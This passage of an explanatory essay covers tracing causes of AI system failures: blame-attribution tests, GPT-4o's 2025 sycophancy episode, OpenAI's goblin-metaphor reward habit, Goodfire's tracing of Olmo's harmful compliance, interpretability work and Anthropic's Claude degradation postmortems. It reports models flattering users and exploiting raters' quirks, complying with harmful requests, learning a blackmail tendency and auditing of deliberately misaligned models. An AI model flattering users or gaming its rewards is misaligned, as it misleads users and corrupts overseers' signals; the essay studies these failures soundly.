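and its share of the blame is αᵢ = FCᵢ / Σ FCⱼ, where the sum runs over all components. If there are 100 failures, and a detector breaks a relation in 80 of them and a classifier in 40, their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, and their shares are two thirds and one third.

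Chowdhury and D'Souza applied this to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects near the track and passes certain signs and signals to five specialised classifiers. The tests used only two of the classifiers. The detector scored highest under all ten kinds of alteration they report. In fog it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier.

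That ranking suggests looking at the detector first, but the numbers are hard to interpret. By the definition above, the shares should add up to 1. The published scores add up to 1.05 for changes in brightness and only about 0.10 for one kind of noise, so they cannot be the shares the formula defines.

The other tests provide little evidence about whether SETA can identify the component that caused a failure. In a test of three image classifiers that vote, SETA estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points but ranked the wrong one as the weakest. The two lowest accuracies differed by only 0.16 points, so this error hardly matters. None of the classifiers passes its output to another, so the test could not show whether SETA can trace an error from one component to the next. The results for software that reads text in photographs show how stable the output was for seven images,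 but not which component was responsible.

Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores are "correlational, not causal". In the railway system, for example, fog might make the detector draw its box around a speed sign slightly too small, cutting off part of a digit. The relation tolerates small shifts, so the detector would pass. The classifier would then misread the sign and get all the blame, even though correcting the box would have prevented the error.

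The results also depend on the choice of relations. The detector's relations require that it find nothing new in the altered image but allow it to miss things, so a detector that overlooks a signal in fog violates none of them. When a pair counts as a failure for some other reason, the published algorithm also counts a failure against a classifier that ran on the original image but not on the altered one, even if it didn't run only because the detector never called it. SETA also cannot detect errors that a component makes consistently, such as misreading a sign the same way every time.

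A causal test would replace one component's output and rerun the rest of the system, as in the experiment with the crowd workers' corrections. SETA records what every component produced for the original image, so an engineer could rerun the system on the foggy image and substitute the detector's output from the original, clear-weather image. If the classifier then reads the sign correctly, the detector's error was necessary for the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies this kind of replacement to the steps of AI agents.

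### Would a single large model remove the problem?

Today one large model can caption a photograph by itself, without passing a word list between components. Removing the pipeline doesn't necessarily remove the problem of finding the cause of a failure.

There is good evidence that hand-offs between components reduce accuracy. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had language models solve 200 competition mathematics problems. The model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0 percent when it worked in four stages that each received only the previous stage's output, 55.5 percent when every stage also received the original problem, and 79.5 percent in a single call. A single network also has an advantage in training. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) explains that the usual training method can adjust all the layers of one network together, but not the separate components of most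 pipelines. In principle, joint training could correct two compensating errors at the same time.

The mathematics experiments also produced a new case of non-monotonic error. Bu and colleagues built a pipeline that lost information at one known hand-off. Showing the original problem to the stage just before the loss made results worse than no repair for all seven models tested, by 0.5 to 7 percentage points. Showing it to the stage just after the loss was better in every case, and gained 23.5 points with gemma-3-12B. The individual drops are small for a set of 200 problems, and on a second set the earlier repair hurt only three of the seven models, but the later repair kept its advantage on both sets.

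These were small open models, and stronger ones may be affected less. In Liu's tests, the penalty for using all five additions was 32 percent for a small model, 19 percent for a larger one and less than 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. But gemma-4-12B, which solved 86.5 percent of the mathematics problems in one call, still lost 37 points in the four-stage pipeline when the later stages were not given the problem.

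A single model therefore avoids many failures at hand-offs, but its remaining failures can be harder to diagnose. The captioning experiment depended on a word list that a person could read and correct. The intermediate results inside one large network are long lists of numbers, and no crowd worker can tell what those numbers should have been.

The parts of a single model also interact. Researchers often judge a part's importance by switching it off and seeing what changes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switched off one layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This makes the missing layer look less important than it was, just as counterfactual tests on one part of a torch at a time can clear both the battery and the bulb. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore treats a part's causal importance as depending on which other parts are still available.

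In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that nothing new switches on in such cases. They varied the strength of a central signal while four models judged statements true or false. Of the 81 internal units they examined, 52 counteracted the signal roughly in proportion to its strength, much like the component that learned to subtract 3. When the signal is removed, these units stop counteracting it, which looks like a repair. They had selected units whose function they could read from the model's weights, so the proportion may differ across the whole network.

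Even a single model can have hand-offs between its parts. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined models that combine a part for images with a part for language. A simple program could read the positions of points in a chart from the image part with 100 percent accuracy, but less accurately from the language part. This suggests that information is lost between the two parts, but it does not prove that the loss caused the models' wrong answers, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output.

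Investigators can still test such a model from outside by changing the question. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) does this with four models that answer questions about images. One model placed a moth from Europe and Asia on the east coast of North America. It correctly answered yes when asked whether the picture showed a pale tussock moth, so the error did not seem to lie in recognition. The researchers then repeat the original question with the moth's name in it. If the answer is now right, the model had the fact but did not retrieve it from the picture. If the answer is still wrong, they classify the fact as unknown to the model.

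In a small trial, matching the remedy to the predicted type of failure raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points, so the categories are useful. But Vo and colleagues warn against treating them as "causal ground truth". The recognition test is a yes-or-no question that names the moth, which makes it easier than identifying the moth unaided. A model can therefore pass the test even if it failed to recognise the moth when it gave its original answer.

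## How several training changes together made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update four days later because the new version flattered its users. In the captioning experiment, researchers could read what each component passed to the next and correct it. OpenAI had no such intermediate results to inspect, because the flattery came from a combination of changes to the training of a single model.

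AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, sycophantic models exploit quirks in the people who rate their answers, so that the answers look better without being better. OpenAI reported that, besides flattering users, GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### What changed and what the tests showed

OpenAI explained the failure twice. Its first, short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good outage report.

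OpenAI first trains a model on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training software scores them. The software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, each rating one quality, such as correctness, safety or whether users like the answer. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

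The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Before the launch, the company checked the new model in several ways:

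| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Conversations with the model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks tracked sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good metrics, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

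The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it counted thumbs up and down, the same kind of feedback the update had used to train the model. If flattery wins approval, it raises both the training reward and the trial result, so the trial could not be used to detect that approval was a poor guide to quality. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on thumbs up and down.

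OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and watched the early reactions for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

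The rollback was a counterfactual test of the whole update. An earlier version of the model gave more balanced answers, which suggests that the training caused the problem, rather than a fault in the software that serves the model. But the rollback removed every change at once, so it could not show which ones mattered. L3Harris had the same difficulty after it blocked two radio and radar sites together.

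### How firmly OpenAI stated the cause

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the flattery was an interaction failure.

The support for this view varies by change. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not explain how fresher data might have contributed. The company published this account four days after the rollback began and mentioned no experiment in which it retrained the model without one of the changes.

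Some retellings reduce OpenAI's tentative account of several causes to a single root cause. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI blamed too much training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the other training signals. OpenAI's first statement can be read this way, but in its second, the company attributed the weakening to the combined effect of the changes.

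OpenAI's main remedies do not depend on which explanation is right. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative.

### How a change of weights reverses the result

Suppose training uses two reward signals, a main one and one for user approval. The scores below are invented. The last two columns give the weighted totals, with the weight on the main reward listed first.

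| Answer | Main reward | User approval | Total at 0.8 and 0.2 | Total at 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

For example, the honest answer's total under the first weights is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. When the weights change, each answer's scores on the two signals stay the same, but the flattering answer now has the higher total. If u is the weight on approval, the honest answer's total is 1 − 0.6u and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3u. The totals are equal when u is 4/9, or about 0.44.

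Even a small lead in total reward matters, because training repeats the adjustment many times. In a simple model, each adjustment multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.1 × d), where d is that answer's lead. With a lead of 0.14, 500 adjustments raise the share of flattering answers from 1 percent to about 92 percent. A lead of 0.05 has the same effect after 1,400 adjustments.

Now suppose that three changes bring the weight on approval from 0.2 to 0.6. The thumbs signal adds 0.2, and memory and fresher data add 0.1 each. (Memory and data have no reward weight of their own, so this treats their effect as equivalent to a shift in the weights.)

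| Changes included | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Memory alone, or data alone | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Thumbs alone | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Memory and data | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Thumbs with memory, or thumbs with data | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

An engineer who tests each change alone will find that the honest answer wins every time. The changes' effects on the weight add up, and the harm appears only when their sum crosses a threshold, much as extra traffic and missing servers combined to cause the Microsoft outage. Measuring the honest answer's lead could still have given some warning, because it falls from 0.22 to 0.04 when the thumbs signal is the only change.

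In this example, removing the thumbs signal from the full update stops the flattery, while removing memory or data alone does not. But this result depends on the numbers chosen. If each of the three changes added 0.15, any two of them would bring the weight to 0.5, which is enough for the model to flatter users. Removing any single change would then leave the flattery in place, and the counterfactual test would identify none of the three as a cause, as with the broken torch. OpenAI's accounts give no weights, so outsiders cannot tell which example is closer to what happened.

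### Why a cause in training is hard to isolate

Engineers could find out which changes caused the flattery by retraining the model with different sets of changes, but each run is expensive. With k changes there are 2ᵏ combinations, so three changes give 8 and ten give 1,024. OpenAI says an update often contains many minor adjustments, which it tests independently and then combines. Leaving out one change at a time takes only k runs, but it can miss the cause, as the last example shows. With ten changes, leaving out each possible pair takes another 45 runs.

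Inspecting the finished parameters does not replace these runs, because a parameter's final value doesn't show how much each influence changed it. Suppose that training moves one parameter from 0.30 to 0.35. User approval may have raised it by 0.05 while the main reward had no effect, or approval may have raised it by 0.20 while the main reward lowered it by 0.15. An adaptive controller has few enough parameters to log and plot as they drift, but a language model has billions.

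The better evidence is in the training records, if the company keeps them. Useful records would include the responses the model wrote during training and each response's score from each reward signal.

### Goblins in OpenAI's later models

A year later, OpenAI used such records to investigate why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal.

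The company first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not seem alarming, and their cause remained unknown until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one.

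The investigators then looked at which responses mentioned goblins. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy personality came with instructions to be playful, which explained part of the difference.

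To find the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with those words higher. This is stronger evidence than the concentration in one personality, because the comparison holds the task constant.

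Goblins also turned up in responses without the Nerdy instructions, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses with them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. It also described a loop that could strengthen the habit. The model writes a response with a goblin, the reward favours it, and engineers later reuse the response as an example for further training. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

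This loop helps explain why removing the original source was not enough. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI eventually instructed the model in Codex to avoid them.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the rise in creature words is good but incomplete. Another influence that favoured these words everywhere could also have raised mentions in both settings at once. Training the same model without the reward would test this. OpenAI removed the reward but also filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later decline in mentions of goblins would not show which step had worked.

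Flattery would be harder to trace this way because someone has to judge whether praise is deserved, whereas software can count mentions of goblins. Those mentions were also concentrated in one small part of ChatGPT, so the investigators knew which of the many reward signals to examine first.

### Tracing a behaviour to individual examples

Researchers who have all of the training data can sometimes go further. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and their training data, described such a case in September 2026. Its model Olmo 3 had become more capable after preference training, which uses pairs of responses with one marked as better. But it had also become more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

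The company Goodfire traced part of this change to particular pairs of responses in the data. In these pairs, the response marked as better went along with a harmful request, and the other discouraged the model from answering. Goodfire then changed the data and measured whether Olmo became safer without losing its other gains. This counterfactual test was possible because outsiders could rerun Ai2's training and compare the results with the published versions of the model.

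Goodfire's method also predicts, before a full training run, what preference training will change. It predicted that Olmo would become more willing to write fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the nearby fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for. Such a method might have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when it had no test for sycophancy, although predicting the effect of labelled pairs differs from predicting the effect of several reward signals.

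Goodfire's success may not carry over to influences that no single example displays. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) call the general question of how models learn from their data an open problem. When a behaviour is obvious in the documents, another language model can often identify the documents responsible, but this is much harder when the influence is subtle and spread across the whole dataset. They cite experiments in which one model learned from another's responses and picked up unwanted traits, including a tendency to blackmail. This happened even after the researchers had filtered out documents that obviously displayed the trait, so deleting every mention of goblins from a dataset may not remove everything that encourages a model to mention them.

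### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside its network. Much of their work is on neurons, small units that each compute one number, called an activation, from the numbers they receive. If each neuron had one recognisable function, an investigator could look for the neurons involved in praise or agreement and check whether an update had changed them.

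For years the evidence suggested that a single neuron could represent unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same ones. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish this view, rejected it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the neuron detected a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

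Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Roughly 90 percent of these halves had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The new figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise.

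Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar result in a different way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the writer of a Gospel. In both cases it contributes the name "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

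Being able to interpret individual neurons does not necessarily narrow a failure down to a few of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so switching them off one at a time could miss every neuron involved. The number of neurons in use poses a similar problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this on 23 open models by switching off the weakest neurons until predictions became slightly worse. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as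 many as the smallest.

Other researchers doubt that the new findings change much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent do not necessarily conflict, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still not know how they work together to produce an answer. Similarly, the five-part circuit was hard to diagnose even though the job of every part was known exactly.

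Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms inside a network. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now favoured research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason was that Claude and other AI systems had taken unwanted actions, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and investigators needed to find the root causes. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

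Some of these more practical tools already help with diagnosis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a model before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into test models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Auditing agents with this tool did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without its training data. But the training rewards a description for allowing an accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true, so the researchers checked their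 findings with other methods.

Such a comparison between the old and new versions of GPT-4o might have revealed a shift towards agreement before the launch, even without a test designed for sycophancy. It would have been much less useful for telling apart the effects of the thumbs signal, memory and fresher data. If several reward signals act in the same training run, they change the same neurons, so the comparison shows only their combined effect. To separate them, OpenAI would still need versions of the model trained with and without each change, or records of how each signal had scored the model's responses.

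## Two periods of degraded Claude output with three overlapping causes each

In August 2025 and March 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced each decline to three separate causes in the software and settings around its models, whereas OpenAI's training had changed GPT-4o itself. The problems at Anthropic affected which server handled a request, how software picked words from a model's output, and what text the model received.

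### Three faults in the servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025. At that time the company ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

On 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. Short requests got worse answers there, but the error affected only about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4's traffic. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went there.

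The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose 16 percent of messages were misrouted independently of each other. In a conversation of 20 messages, 97 percent of users would then see at least one bad answer, and the typical user would see about three. With sticky routing, most users see no bad answers, while a few get them almost every time. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software, had at least one message misrouted during the period.

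On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. The third fault became active a day later and came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip.

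| Model | Routing error | Output corruption | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; repair began 4 September | 25 August to 2 September | Possible, but engineers could not reproduce it |
| Opus 4 and 4.1 | Not reported | 25 to 28 August | Not reported |
| Haiku 3.5 | Not reported | Not reported | Confirmed; reversed 4 September |
| Opus 3 | Not reported | Not reported | Possible; reversed 12 September |

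### How removing a workaround exposed an older fault

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Other software then discards the very improbable ones and picks among the rest at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always take the most probable token.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround for that case. They later traced the problem to mixing two number formats. The models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The part of the TPU that processes lists of numbers works in 32 bits, so the compiler could convert some steps to 32 bits to speed up the code. As a result, steps that should have agreed on the highest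 probability used slightly different numbers.

A much simplified example, with an invented probability, shows how a token can disappear. Suppose the best token has a probability of 0.4010. The nearest number in the 16-bit format is about 0.4004. One step finds the highest probability in 32 bits, which is 0.4010. The next step keeps only tokens that reach this value, but it reads the 16-bit numbers. The best token is stored there as 0.4004, so the software discards it.

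On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that corrected the mismatch. The engineers also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem it addressed.

But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an operation called approximate top-k. Exact top-k returns the k largest numbers in a list. The approximate version may get some of the smallest of those wrong, which hardly matters because the software rarely picks those tokens. On TPUs, however, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token. Both faults could produce the same symptom, so when engineers repaired the first and removed the workaround, the second became visible and the repair looked like the cause of the symptom.

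The 26 August change and the top-k fault both pass the counterfactual test, but restoring the workaround would have left the top-k fault in place, where the next rewrite could have exposed it again. Anthropic instead switched to exact top-k, which the engineers found was now fast enough to use.

Unlike most parts of an AI system, top-k has an exact specification. Anyone can check its answer by sorting the list, and Anthropic's engineers confirmed the fault by running the same code on ordinary processors, where it gave correct results. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) and noted that the company's planned remedies relied mostly on more evaluations of the model's answers. The criticism is fair for a function this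 easy to specify, but a unit test would have caught the fault only if it covered the conditions that triggered it.

### Why the same prompt could work and then fail

The top-k fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. A batch is the group of requests a server processes together, and its size depends on how many other people are using the server then. A user who sent a failed prompt again could therefore get a good answer, because the prompt could be processed in a batch of a different size.

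The behaviour also changed with the operations that ran before and after top-k, and with whether debugging tools were on. The tools probably had this effect because a compiler optimises neighbouring operations together. A tool that records an intermediate result adds an operation, or makes the program store a number that it would otherwise pass straight on. The compiler then produces different instructions for the chip, which may not trigger the fault. Programmers call a fault that changes or disappears when they examine it a heisenbug. Correct output with the debugging tools on does not show that the program works without them.

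Language models can give different answers to the same prompt even when nothing is wrong. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes sending the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. In theory, that setting should always produce the same answer, but the model produced 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

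Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Running a language model involves many long sums, and the software divides them up differently for different batch sizes to use the whole chip, so the results differ very slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference is enough to change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

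Many programmers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish their work. The researchers rejected this because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave the same result every time. They then replaced the operations that depended on batch size with versions that always add in the same order. All 1,000 answers became identical, which is strong evidence for their explanation. The replacements were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the faster of two modified versions took 42 seconds.

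This ordinary variation makes a real fault harder to recognise, since an engineer who cannot reproduce a bad answer may attribute it to chance. The slower software could help, because if results don't depend on batch size, a fault like the one in top-k must appear every time for a given prompt or not at all.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code sends a developer's instructions to a Claude model and lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes a second wave of complaints to three changes to Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic found no fault in the API, the interface through which other software uses the models directly.

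On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting influences how much reasoning Claude writes out before it acts. At high effort, it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most of them kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company restored high effort on 7 April and called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff".

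On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to reduce the processing needed to resume old conversations. Before each reply, the model has to process the whole conversation, but a cache stores the results for earlier messages so that only the latest one needs new work. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, explained on the discussion site Hacker News that the cache no longer helps once a session has been idle for more than an hour, so the model has to process the whole conversation again at the next message. Anthropic decided to delete Claude's old reasoning once at that point, so that the model would have less to process.

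Instead, the program deleted the reasoning on every later turn as well. Suppose Claude left a function alone because another program depended on it. A few turns later, the conversation would still show Claude's edits but not that reason, so Claude might change the function. If the user sent a message while Claude was still working on a task, the program deleted even the reasoning for that task. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. The deletions also kept changing the stored conversation, so the cache no longer matched it. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

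On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. It also added an instruction to the system prompt to use at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. According to Anthropic, it hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", so this was at least partly an interaction failure.

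| Dates in 2026 | What was active |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower default effort, and lost reasoning in sessions that had been idle |
| 7 to 9 April | Lost reasoning in sessions that had been idle |
| 10 to 15 April | None of the three |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limit |

According to these dates, only the lower effort and the caching bug were active at the same time. The complaints still mixed the effects of all three causes, because users were comparing experiences from different weeks.

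Two unrelated experiments hid the caching bug from Anthropic's staff. One, on message queueing, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a quick test would not normally include. It got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm it.

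### Why no single cause fitted the complaints

In both Claude incidents, several faults produced separate failures that users experienced as one decline, whereas in the Microsoft outage several conditions combined to produce one failure. A misrouted Sonnet 4 request and a Thai word in an Opus 4.1 answer had unrelated causes, so no single theory could explain both. Some users also had no trouble. Anthropic wrote that the 2025 complaints "didn't point to any single cause" and looked like random degradation.

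Reversing a change is normally a good test of whether it caused a problem, but here the total number of complaints was a poor measure of the result. The output corruption stopped affecting the Opus models on 28 August 2025, but complaints spiked the next day because of the load-balancing change. Anyone who had blamed the corruption for the complaints would have had reason to drop that explanation just as part of the problem went away. Similarly, when Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April 2026, the assistant still forgot things for people affected by the caching bug. They could reasonably conclude that effort had never been the problem.

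An explanation can also persist because it is partly right. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Cherny had attributed the complaints to the lower effort setting. Two days later, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company was still answering questions by pointing to a post from Cherny and to the effort setting. It had fixed the caching bug by then.

Evaluations missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because averages hide a problem that affects few requests. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of test problems when requests go to the right server and 60 percent when they don't. The overall score falls by 0.16 points if 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, and by 3.2 points if 16 percent are. On a test of 1,000 problems, the score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the difference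 between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points. An engineer couldn't detect the smaller drop and could mistake even the larger one for noise. An evaluation that doesn't use the live servers would miss the routing error completely. Anthropic has promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Dividing the complaints by model, platform and date works better than adding them up. At most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service went to the wrong servers, compared with 16 percent on Anthropic's own platform. Both ran the same model, so comparing their answers could have pointed to the servers.

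### An outside analysis with an earlier starting date

Three weeks before Anthropic published its account of Claude Code, a user at the chip company AMD tried to diagnose the decline from the outside. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies the user as Stella Laurenzo. Laurenzo posted a complaint on the software site GitHub on 2 April 2026, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). The complaint drew on 6,852 session files, which recorded 234,760 actions such as reading or editing a file.

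The analysis also appears under another GitHub user's name. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) explains that Claude itself produced the analysis from that user's data. The data files cover four software projects between 30 January and 1 April.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
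| Edits to a file that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |

The analysis also estimates how much Claude was reasoning. Claude Code stopped showing the reasoning in March, but each hidden passage still came with a signature, a string of characters whose length closely tracks the passage's. By this estimate, the median passage had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

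These dates do not fit Anthropic's account well. Most of the decline had happened before 4 March, when the first of the company's three changes took effect. The caching bug began less than a week before the data end, and the length limit came two weeks after they end. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms "align closely" with the three causes, which is true of the kind of symptom, such as careless edits, but not of the timing.

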